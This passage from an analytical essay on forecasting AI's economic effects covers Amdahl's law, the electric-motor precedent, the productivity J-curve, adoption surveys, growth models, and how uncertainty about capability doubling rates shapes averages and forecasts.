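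Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening. If it stayed at 33-fold, the delay would be only about 20 months at four months per doubling. The delay would be far longer if the 80% horizon on real work grows as slowly as the table suggests. Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this, and Google has published figures for only one period.

thezvi, writing before Naam's post, read METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that no clear bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration. That isn't quite the opposite of Naam's claim, because agents can speed up research without finishing many tasks alone. In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists the gap between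 clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI.

### More code than finished software

In software development, AI has increased activity more than results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

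Amdahl's formula can reproduce the first two numbers. A rise of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding had taken about 36% of the work needed for a release, the whole process would be 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3 times as fast. The remaining 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing.

Other explanations fit equally well. AI may produce longer code for the same function, or developers may use the extra capacity for small changes that don't justify a release. Software could also have fewer faults without more releases, an improvement this comparison wouldn't measure. The download figures suggest another limit, which is the time people have to try new programs. If all developers release more, the average release should get fewer users than before. The results are good evidence against measuring economic effect by lines of code, but weaker evidence that the extra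 code is worthless.

### What factories did with electricity

Firms can shrink a bottleneck by changing the work around it. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that existing jobs were defined before AI, and that companies may gain a great deal by making jobs less messy and easier to divide. They could then build sequences of tasks in which AI is reliable at every step, instead of fitting it into sequences designed for people. In Amdahl's terms, reorganisation raises *s* even if the models stay the same.

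The best-studied precedent is the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the slow effect of computers on productivity with that of electricity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

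A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand near a shaft, often on several floors, and all the shafts turned even when only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

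The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and few engineers or architects knew how to design one. Owners also had little reason to abandon a steam-powered plant that still worked. In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated by about five percentage points a year, and David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that most of the benefit went to industries that used electricity, and comparatively little to the industry that supplied it.

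AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the delay. A company can use a new model over the internet without constructing a building, and the model may help redesign the work. But models are less predictable than motors. A model can complete one task and fail at another that looks much the same, so firms have to learn where to trust it as well as where to use it. The electric motor shows that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but the forty years it took are not a reliable estimate for AI.

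### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) pointed out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend money and labour on things such as new procedures, staff training and well-organised data, which official figures mostly don't count as output.

If a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day and moves ten of them to redesign its work around AI, output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are producing something valuable. If all 100 later return to production and make 130 units a day, measured productivity jumps. The statistics first understate the firm's productivity because they leave out the investment in redesign, and later attribute the gain to the workers and machines they count. On a chart, measured productivity dips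 and then climbs in a J shape.

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimated that by the end of 2017, after decades of investment in computers and software, the true level of American productivity was 15.9% higher than official figures showed. The estimate infers the value of intangible assets from how investors value companies, so it depends on investors having judged those assets sensibly.

People could use the J-curve theory to excuse any disappointing result. Flat productivity might be the low point of a J-curve, or the tool might not help much. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of a J-curve in American manufacturing. Plants that adopted industrial AI initially became less productive and less profitable, with the losses mainly at older businesses. Earlier adopters grew faster over time, but this result covers only businesses that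 survived, so it overstates the gains for adopters as a whole.

### Adoption and profit

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on what the survey asks. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites an American comparison in which 7% of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17% said they used it in any business function. He also notes that studies find positive but limited productivity effects on average, and that adoption is concentrated in large, young firms that already relied heavily on digital technology.

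Answers to a survey question that hasn't changed give a better idea of how fast adoption is growing. According to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If that growth is exponential, the share doubles about every 28 months, while the time horizons of leading models have been doubling every few months. The survey probably misses growth within firms, since it counts a company where one person uses a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations.

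McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This pattern is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with companies buying AI because their rivals do.

Profit is an imperfect test. If AI lowers costs for every firm in an industry, competition can lead firms to pass the savings to customers through lower prices or better quality, leaving profits unchanged. The benefit would then appear in national output but not in the answers to McKinsey's question.

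Some of the delay comes from adapting a general tool to a particular firm, which economists call co-invention. Castellacci gives the example of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which bought a standard AI assistant from the software company SAP and gave it 200,000 pages of KPMG's records from past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors could buy the same assistant, but the difficult part was deciding which of three million documents to give it.

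A better model might have made that choice quicker, but it wouldn't have removed the need for it. Earlier research on business computing found that co-invention costs more when the use is more complex or unusual. This is a reason to expect AI to spread quickly for standard tasks and slowly for unusual ones. Researchers know little about which firms use AI for which kind of task. Only four of the 44 recent studies that Castellacci reviewed recorded what firms were using AI for.

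Firms also have to trust the results. Claude Mythos Preview has completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours, but *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, argued that such a record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A firm that is liable for mistakes has good reason to keep a person checking the work, even where checking costs more than the average mistake.

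### Why estimates of economic growth differ so much

Economists disagree far more about AI's effect on growth than they usually do about a technology's effects. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate. It starts from the standard result that, for small changes, the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's costs that a technology affects multiplied by the average saving on those costs.

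Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, and that firms could profitably automate 23% of these within ten years. That gives 4.6%. Experiments with early AI tools suggested labour savings of about 27%, and since labour is only part of the cost, he put the total saving at 14.4%. The result is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a productivity gain of 0.66% over the entire decade. Because later tasks would probably be harder for AI than those in the early experiments, he considered a gain nearer 0.5% more likely.

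In Amdahl's formula, Acemoglu's assumptions correspond to *s* = 0.046 and *k* = 1.17. Even if AI did that 4.6% of the work at no cost, productivity would rise by less than 5%, so his estimate is low mainly because *s* is small. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings estimate was based on tools that developers have since replaced several times. Both inputs now look low for what models can do, though they look less obviously wrong for what firms have reorganised to use.

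In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu, but with different estimates for the inputs. Their median result is a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 7% over a decade, which is roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will have large effects, but over decades. It counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. The paper distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, each of which moves at its own speed. People, organisations and institutions limit the speed of adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in its developer's own tests but missed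 two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

At the high end, *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, can produce economic growth of tens of percent a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy in recent decades. In the model, investment buys compute, and compute and better algorithms together determine which tasks AI can do. Automating tasks raises output, part of which pays for more compute. GATE includes the costs of expanding investment quickly. Its results depend strongly on how much compute full automation would require, which nobody knows.

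The fast growth comes from removing the shortage of workers. Adding machines without adding workers normally lowers the output per machine, which holds growth down. If AI and robots could do all the work, output per machine would no longer have to fall. The growth rate of capital is the share of output that people invest, multiplied by output per unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. If people invest 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out, capital grows by about 3% a year. If each dollar of capital produced a full dollar of output instead, capital would grow by 20% a year with the same share invested.

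80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* makes a broader argument of this kind based on three feedback loops, and explicitly assumes that digital workers will arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Such arguments are strongest when they describe what would follow from nearly complete automation. They give less guidance about an economy where AI does half the work, because the remaining half could limit total output.

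### How easily one task can replace another

How much the remaining half matters depends on substitution. Amdahl's formula assumes that a job always needs its steps in the same proportions. Across an economy, people can buy more of what becomes cheap and less of what stays expensive. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If workers can move freely between tasks, the productivity gain is

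((1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^(*σ* − 1))^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

With *σ* = 0 this is Amdahl's formula, and as *σ* approaches 1 it becomes *k*^*s*. The table shows the gain when AI automates tasks that account for 60% of costs.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI 10 times as productive | AI 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 600 |

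If the elasticity is below 1, the remaining human tasks impose a ceiling, which is 6.25 for an elasticity of 0.5. If it is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. Two economists who agree completely about what AI can do could therefore make growth forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred.

History suggests that many broad categories of goods and services are poor substitutes for one another. As farming became much more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food, because they didn't eat proportionally more, and a larger share on services such as health care and education, where productivity grew slowly. If AI follows this pattern, cheap software and analysis will become a small part of spending, and growth will depend on whatever still needs people. The pattern might not hold if AI leads to substitutes for those services, such as a drug that replaces months of hospital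 care.

### How fast organisations change

How quickly firms reorganise matters as much as how much work is eventually automated. Suppose models could already do 60% of the economy's work at almost no cost, and tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. Once firms had fully reorganised, productivity would be 2.5 times as high. If that took 40 years, it would add about 2.3% a year to productivity, a large gain but one with historical precedents. Over 12 years it would add about 8% a year, and over three years about 36%. The models and the final level of productivity are the same in each case, but faster reorganisation would put very different strains on workers and governments than slower reorganisation.

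The commentator Hanania observes that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or catastrophe listen to people in the industry. Market indicators alone don't settle the question. The share of firms reporting an effect on profit is flat, but AI companies' revenue has multiplied within a year, so customers evidently expect to benefit from what they are buying.

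New companies may change the economy before old ones adapt. David found that young and rapidly growing industries were among the first to use electric motors well, because they were building new factories anyway. A firm founded in 2026 can design its work around AI from the start. If such firms take customers from established ones, the economy can reorganise faster than most of its existing companies do. This happens more slowly among hospitals, schools and public agencies, which new competitors rarely replace.

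## How to reason about effects when the growth rate is unknown

How fast firms reorganise and how much the models improve in the meantime both matter a great deal for the economy, and nobody knows either rate. The difficulty of modelling growth in machine learning leaves large effects possible, but it doesn't make fast growth likely, because slow growth is just as hard to rule out. The two possibilities still don't cancel out. When growth compounds, a rate above the expected one raises the total by much more than a rate equally far below would reduce it.

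### Three doubling times

Suppose the time horizon of leading models is equally likely to double every 3.6, 7 or 12 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that it has doubled every 3.6 months since 2024. METR's long-run figure is about 7 months, and 12 months would be a marked slowdown.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months | Average | Average divided by middle case |
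|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 35 | 8 | 356 | 10 |
| 5 | 104,000 | 380 | 32 | 34,800 | 92 |

After three years, the fast case accounts for 96% of the average. The horizon grows 35-fold or less in the other two cases, so the average is not a prediction.

A simpler example shows why uncertainty raises the average. If a forecaster expects five doublings, the horizon grows 32-fold. If three and seven doublings are equally likely instead, the outcomes are 8 and 128, and their average is 68. In general, if the number of doublings is equally likely to be *d* above or *d* below the expected number *n*, the average factor is

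2^*n* × (2^*d* + 2^(−*d*)) / 2.

Suppose a quantity is equally likely to double *n* + *d* times or *n* − *d* times. Its average growth factor is 2^*n* × (2^*d* + 2^(−*d*))/2. The part after 2^*n* is greater than 1 for any positive *d* and increases with *d*. The average exceeds 2^*n* because of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, is at least as large as its value at the average input. The range also widens as *d* increases, because the higher outcome is 4^*d* times the lower one. An error in the growth rate repeats every year, so *d* grows with time.

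Convexity explains only part of the tenfold gap after three years. The fast case is about five doublings above the middle one, while the slow case is only two below it, which raises the average to about six doublings. That gives a factor of 66, almost twice the middle case. Convexity accounts for the increase from 66 to 356.

Small errors in the rate also matter. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth over three years is a factor of 1,024. Changing the doubling time by 10%, slightly more than any change ErnestScribbler found in his checks, would make that factor about 550 or 2,200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended its trend by three years and got a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of its interval for yearly capability growth is only 1.5 times the bottom, but the resulting time horizons differ by a factor of more than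 11.

### If growth hits a ceiling

The fast case supplies nearly all of the average, so a ceiling on growth that affects only that case can still lower the average sharply. If nothing could grow more than 100-fold in three years, the average would fall from 356 to 48. With a limit of 50-fold, it would be 31, which is below the middle case. The average also falls if the fast growth is temporary. If the 3.6-month doubling time lasted one more year and then returned to seven months, the fast case would give about 109-fold growth, and the average would be 51.

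The highest figure is also hard to interpret. Leading models can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week, so a thousandfold increase would mean finishing tasks that take a person about 20 working years. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and a firm would normally give it to a team.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is, so a forecaster has to average over possible ceilings too. If a 100-fold limit and no limit are equally likely, the average is about 200. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers which limits still look plausible after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Davidson, who built an influential model of how AI could speed up AI research, argues that progress roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories he has seen economists endorse. He still thinks it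 possible that compute will become a bottleneck later, or that much progress depends on algorithms that work only at ever larger scales. So although he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he used to, he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

The objection holds for the average, and anyone who quotes that average should state the ceiling it assumes. It is a weaker objection to the claim that large growth is possible. Even with the 100-fold limit, the fast case is as likely as before and still gives almost three times as much growth as the middle case.

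### From longer tasks to larger effects

A thousandfold longer time horizon doesn't produce a thousand times as much output, so the relevant average is over effects rather than horizons. These two averages can differ greatly. If horizons on real work doubled half as often as those on benchmarks, the three factors would be 32, 6 and 3, and their average would be only 2.3 times the middle case. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

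The steps in a job that AI can't yet do reduce the effect further. Suppose AI can already do 20% of a job at almost no cost, each doubling of the horizon adds six percentage points, and the remaining work takes as long as before.

| Doubling time | Share of the job after three years | Speed of the whole job | Speed if AI can never do more than 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 80% | 5.0 times | 2.5 times |
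| 7 months | 51% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 months | 38% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Average | | 2.9 times | 2.0 times |

Without the 60% limit, uncertainty about the growth rate raises the average speed by about 40% compared with the middle case, not tenfold. With the limit, it barely raises the average. The figures are invented, but they show that convexity in the horizon doesn't guarantee convexity in the effects.

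Some effects begin only when models pass a threshold, such as being able to carry out a whole cyberattack that previously needed a team. If that requires a horizon 100 times as long, someone who considers only the middle case would conclude that it won't happen within three years, but weighting the cases equally gives a one in three chance. If it requires a horizon 20 times as long, the same person would conclude that it will certainly happen in that time, but the chance is two in three. Accounting for uncertainty about the growth rate raises the estimated chance of crossing distant thresholds and lowers it for near ones.

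This objection changes the argument more than any other because it removes any reason to multiply the effects on a field by the average growth in time horizons. The best reply is that the argument requires only a substantial chance that machine learning systems will reach levels of capability that matter, so it never depended on that multiplication. Estimates of the size of the effects then have to come from evidence about each field.

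### Ignorance and very small chances

Giving every possibility equal weight is not a neutral way to represent ignorance, because the result depends on how a forecaster describes the problem. Suppose we know only that the doubling time is between 3.6 and 12 months. Treating every doubling time in that range as equally likely gives a median of about 25-fold growth over three years. The same range allows between three and ten doublings in that period, and treating every number of doublings as equally likely gives a median of about 90-fold growth. Knowing only the range gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one median over the other.

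The weights should come from evidence. Leading models have kept up the 7-month pace over several years, and the 3.6-month pace more recently. Growth could slow to the 12-month pace if money, chips or new methods run short. Reasonable people will still choose different weights, and the average is sensitive to them. If the fast case gets 10% and the other two split the rest equally, the average is about 122. If the fast case gets only 1%, it is about 32, slightly below the middle case.

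Very small chances cause a worse problem. If the horizon doubled every month, it would grow about 69 billion-fold in three years. Including a one-in-a-million chance of that would add about 69,000 to an average of 356. That case would outweigh everything else in the calculation, even though nobody has evidence for it. Someone could use this method to justify anything by proposing a large enough outcome.

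People often argue for preparing early for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because too little preparation would do more harm than too much. In their review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Excessive precaution also does harm, such as when rules favour large companies over small ones or useful research never starts. This harm is easy to overlook because it is spread out and hard to measure.

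People can usually make a decision without calculating the average, by comparing a probability with a break-even point. Suppose preparing costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 30 if growth is fast. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of fast growth is above one in six, so people who put that chance at 20% and at 50% can agree to prepare. A one-in-a-million chance would justify the same spending only if preparing could prevent a loss of five million units. The objection therefore defeats arguments that rely on tiny chances of enormous outcomes, but not arguments based on a chance of one in three, or even one in eight, if there is evidence for that chance.

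### Mixtures and scenarios

If no single model of the growth can be trusted, a forecaster can give weights to several, combine their probabilities, and update the weights as new evidence arrives. Suppose the fast, middle and slow cases start with equal weights, and a measurement is twice as likely under the fast case as under the middle one and four times as likely as under the slow one. The weights become 4/7 for the fast case, 2/7 for the middle and 1/7 for the slow. The chance of more than 100-fold growth in three years rises from 33% to 57%, and average growth rises from 356-fold to about 600-fold.

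A mixture of models helps only if the models can fail in different ways. Sarma and colleagues found that AI forecasting relies on a few models, mostly built around growth in compute, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the most influential ones. They recommend competing models with different structures. If advanced AI might be only months or a few years away, they expect forecasting to resemble quantitative finance, with many statistical models fed by frequent data on spending, tests and usage, and human analysts who adjust the results. Their review largely assumes that current progress will continue and doesn't work out a scenario of long stagnation, which a mixture for this argument also needs.

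The same review treats forecasts mainly as scenarios for testing plans. Some measures, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test models, are useful in every scenario. Others depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense only if it is not. In exercises held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. thezvi applies a similar test to plans about 2027, rejecting any that need more time than that or would fail if the crucial events came later.

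Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only an 11% chance. Scenarios help show where a plan would fail, but they don't provide the weights for a mixture.

### Expert panels and indicators

Expert panels can judge developments that no formula covers, but Sarma and colleagues doubt their accuracy on distant events. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasters have also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast, though the evidence for this pattern is limited. Prediction platforms have a good record on short, well-defined questions, but they need verifiable criteria, which are often easier to meet than a standard that captures the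 broader idea people care about.

In one 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Such a question can be hard to settle even after the event. For example, Alpöge and Claude produced the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis together, so whether AI "solved" the problem depends on how the question is worded.

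The review recommends frequent contests to forecast milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters build a track record and the better ones can get more weight. Nobody has yet established how far skill at such questions carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

People also reinterpret surprising results to fit what they already believed. To guard against this, a government or company can write down, before the data arrive, what it will measure and what result would make it reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two indicators: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making policy responses automatic, because thresholds are hard to specify and policy changed little when AI passed several that had once seemed remarkable.

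*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested one possible indicator on artificial data. Its method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months under moderate noise, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of trials where nothing had changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an acceleration, and the method detects every real one. After an alarm, the chance that progress has really accelerated is

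0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%.

An alarm more than doubles the probability that progress has accelerated, but it is still more likely to be false than true. Applied to real data, the method found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from around April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold. A rule that automatically applied this threshold would have raised no alarm, although 1.95 and 2 are practically the same.

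What an indicator measures also matters. OpenAI sorts its evidence into inputs to research, the research process and outputs, and wants the law to require AI companies to report such indicators publicly. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, but usage is only an input. A useful set of indicators would also include the success rate on real tasks and the quality of the resulting models.

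### When one growth rate affects every field

Suppose each of ten fields has a one-in-three chance of very large effects within three years. The average number of affected fields is the same whether their chances are independent or all depend on how fast AI improves, but shared dependence makes it much more likely that all of them are affected or none are.

| | Chance that all ten are affected | Chance that none is affected | Average number affected |
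|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 1 in 59,000 | 1.7% | 3.3 |
| One shared growth rate | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 | 3.3 |

Changes in many fields at once are harder to deal with than the same changes one at a time, because societies usually cope with change in one field by drawing on the others. Workers move to other jobs, and governments pay for retraining with taxes on the rest of the economy. Sarma and colleagues warn that these methods may not be enough if AI quickly automates a wide range of mental work, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. Better unemployment insurance and retraining would also take years to set up.

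Shared causes make the forecasts worse too. If the errors in *N* forecasts are equally large, with a typical size *s*, and each pair has a correlation *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

If the error in each forecast has a standard deviation of *s* and the errors are independent, the error in the average of ten forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.32 × *s*. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is 0.74 × *s*, and adding more forecasts can't bring it below 0.71 × *s*. Suppose forecasters in law, medicine and engineering all assume that time horizons double every seven months, but they actually double every 3.6 months. After three years, all of them will have underestimated the horizon by a factor of 29. Averaging their forecasts may partly cancel their separate mistakes about courts, hospitals and factories, but it won't cancel the error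 they share.

Real fields lie between the two rows of the table. A single capability score predicts results on many benchmarks, which suggests a strong shared cause. But judgement may improve more slowly than coding, and hospitals change more slowly than software firms, so effects on different fields are probably less correlated than test scores.

Forecasters also share errors. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano all updated their views, and many others moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Their agreement afterwards is weak confirmation because they were reacting to the same evidence, most of which METR could not publish.

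This also weakens one of the main findings of Sarma and colleagues. They treat the move towards earlier dates as a robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute models, which they call independent. But they acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. If the errors of ten forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average forecast is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

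A better estimate of how fast models are improving at real work would be unusually valuable because forecasts for every field depend on that rate. A study of how hospitals adopt AI, by comparison, improves forecasts for hospitals.
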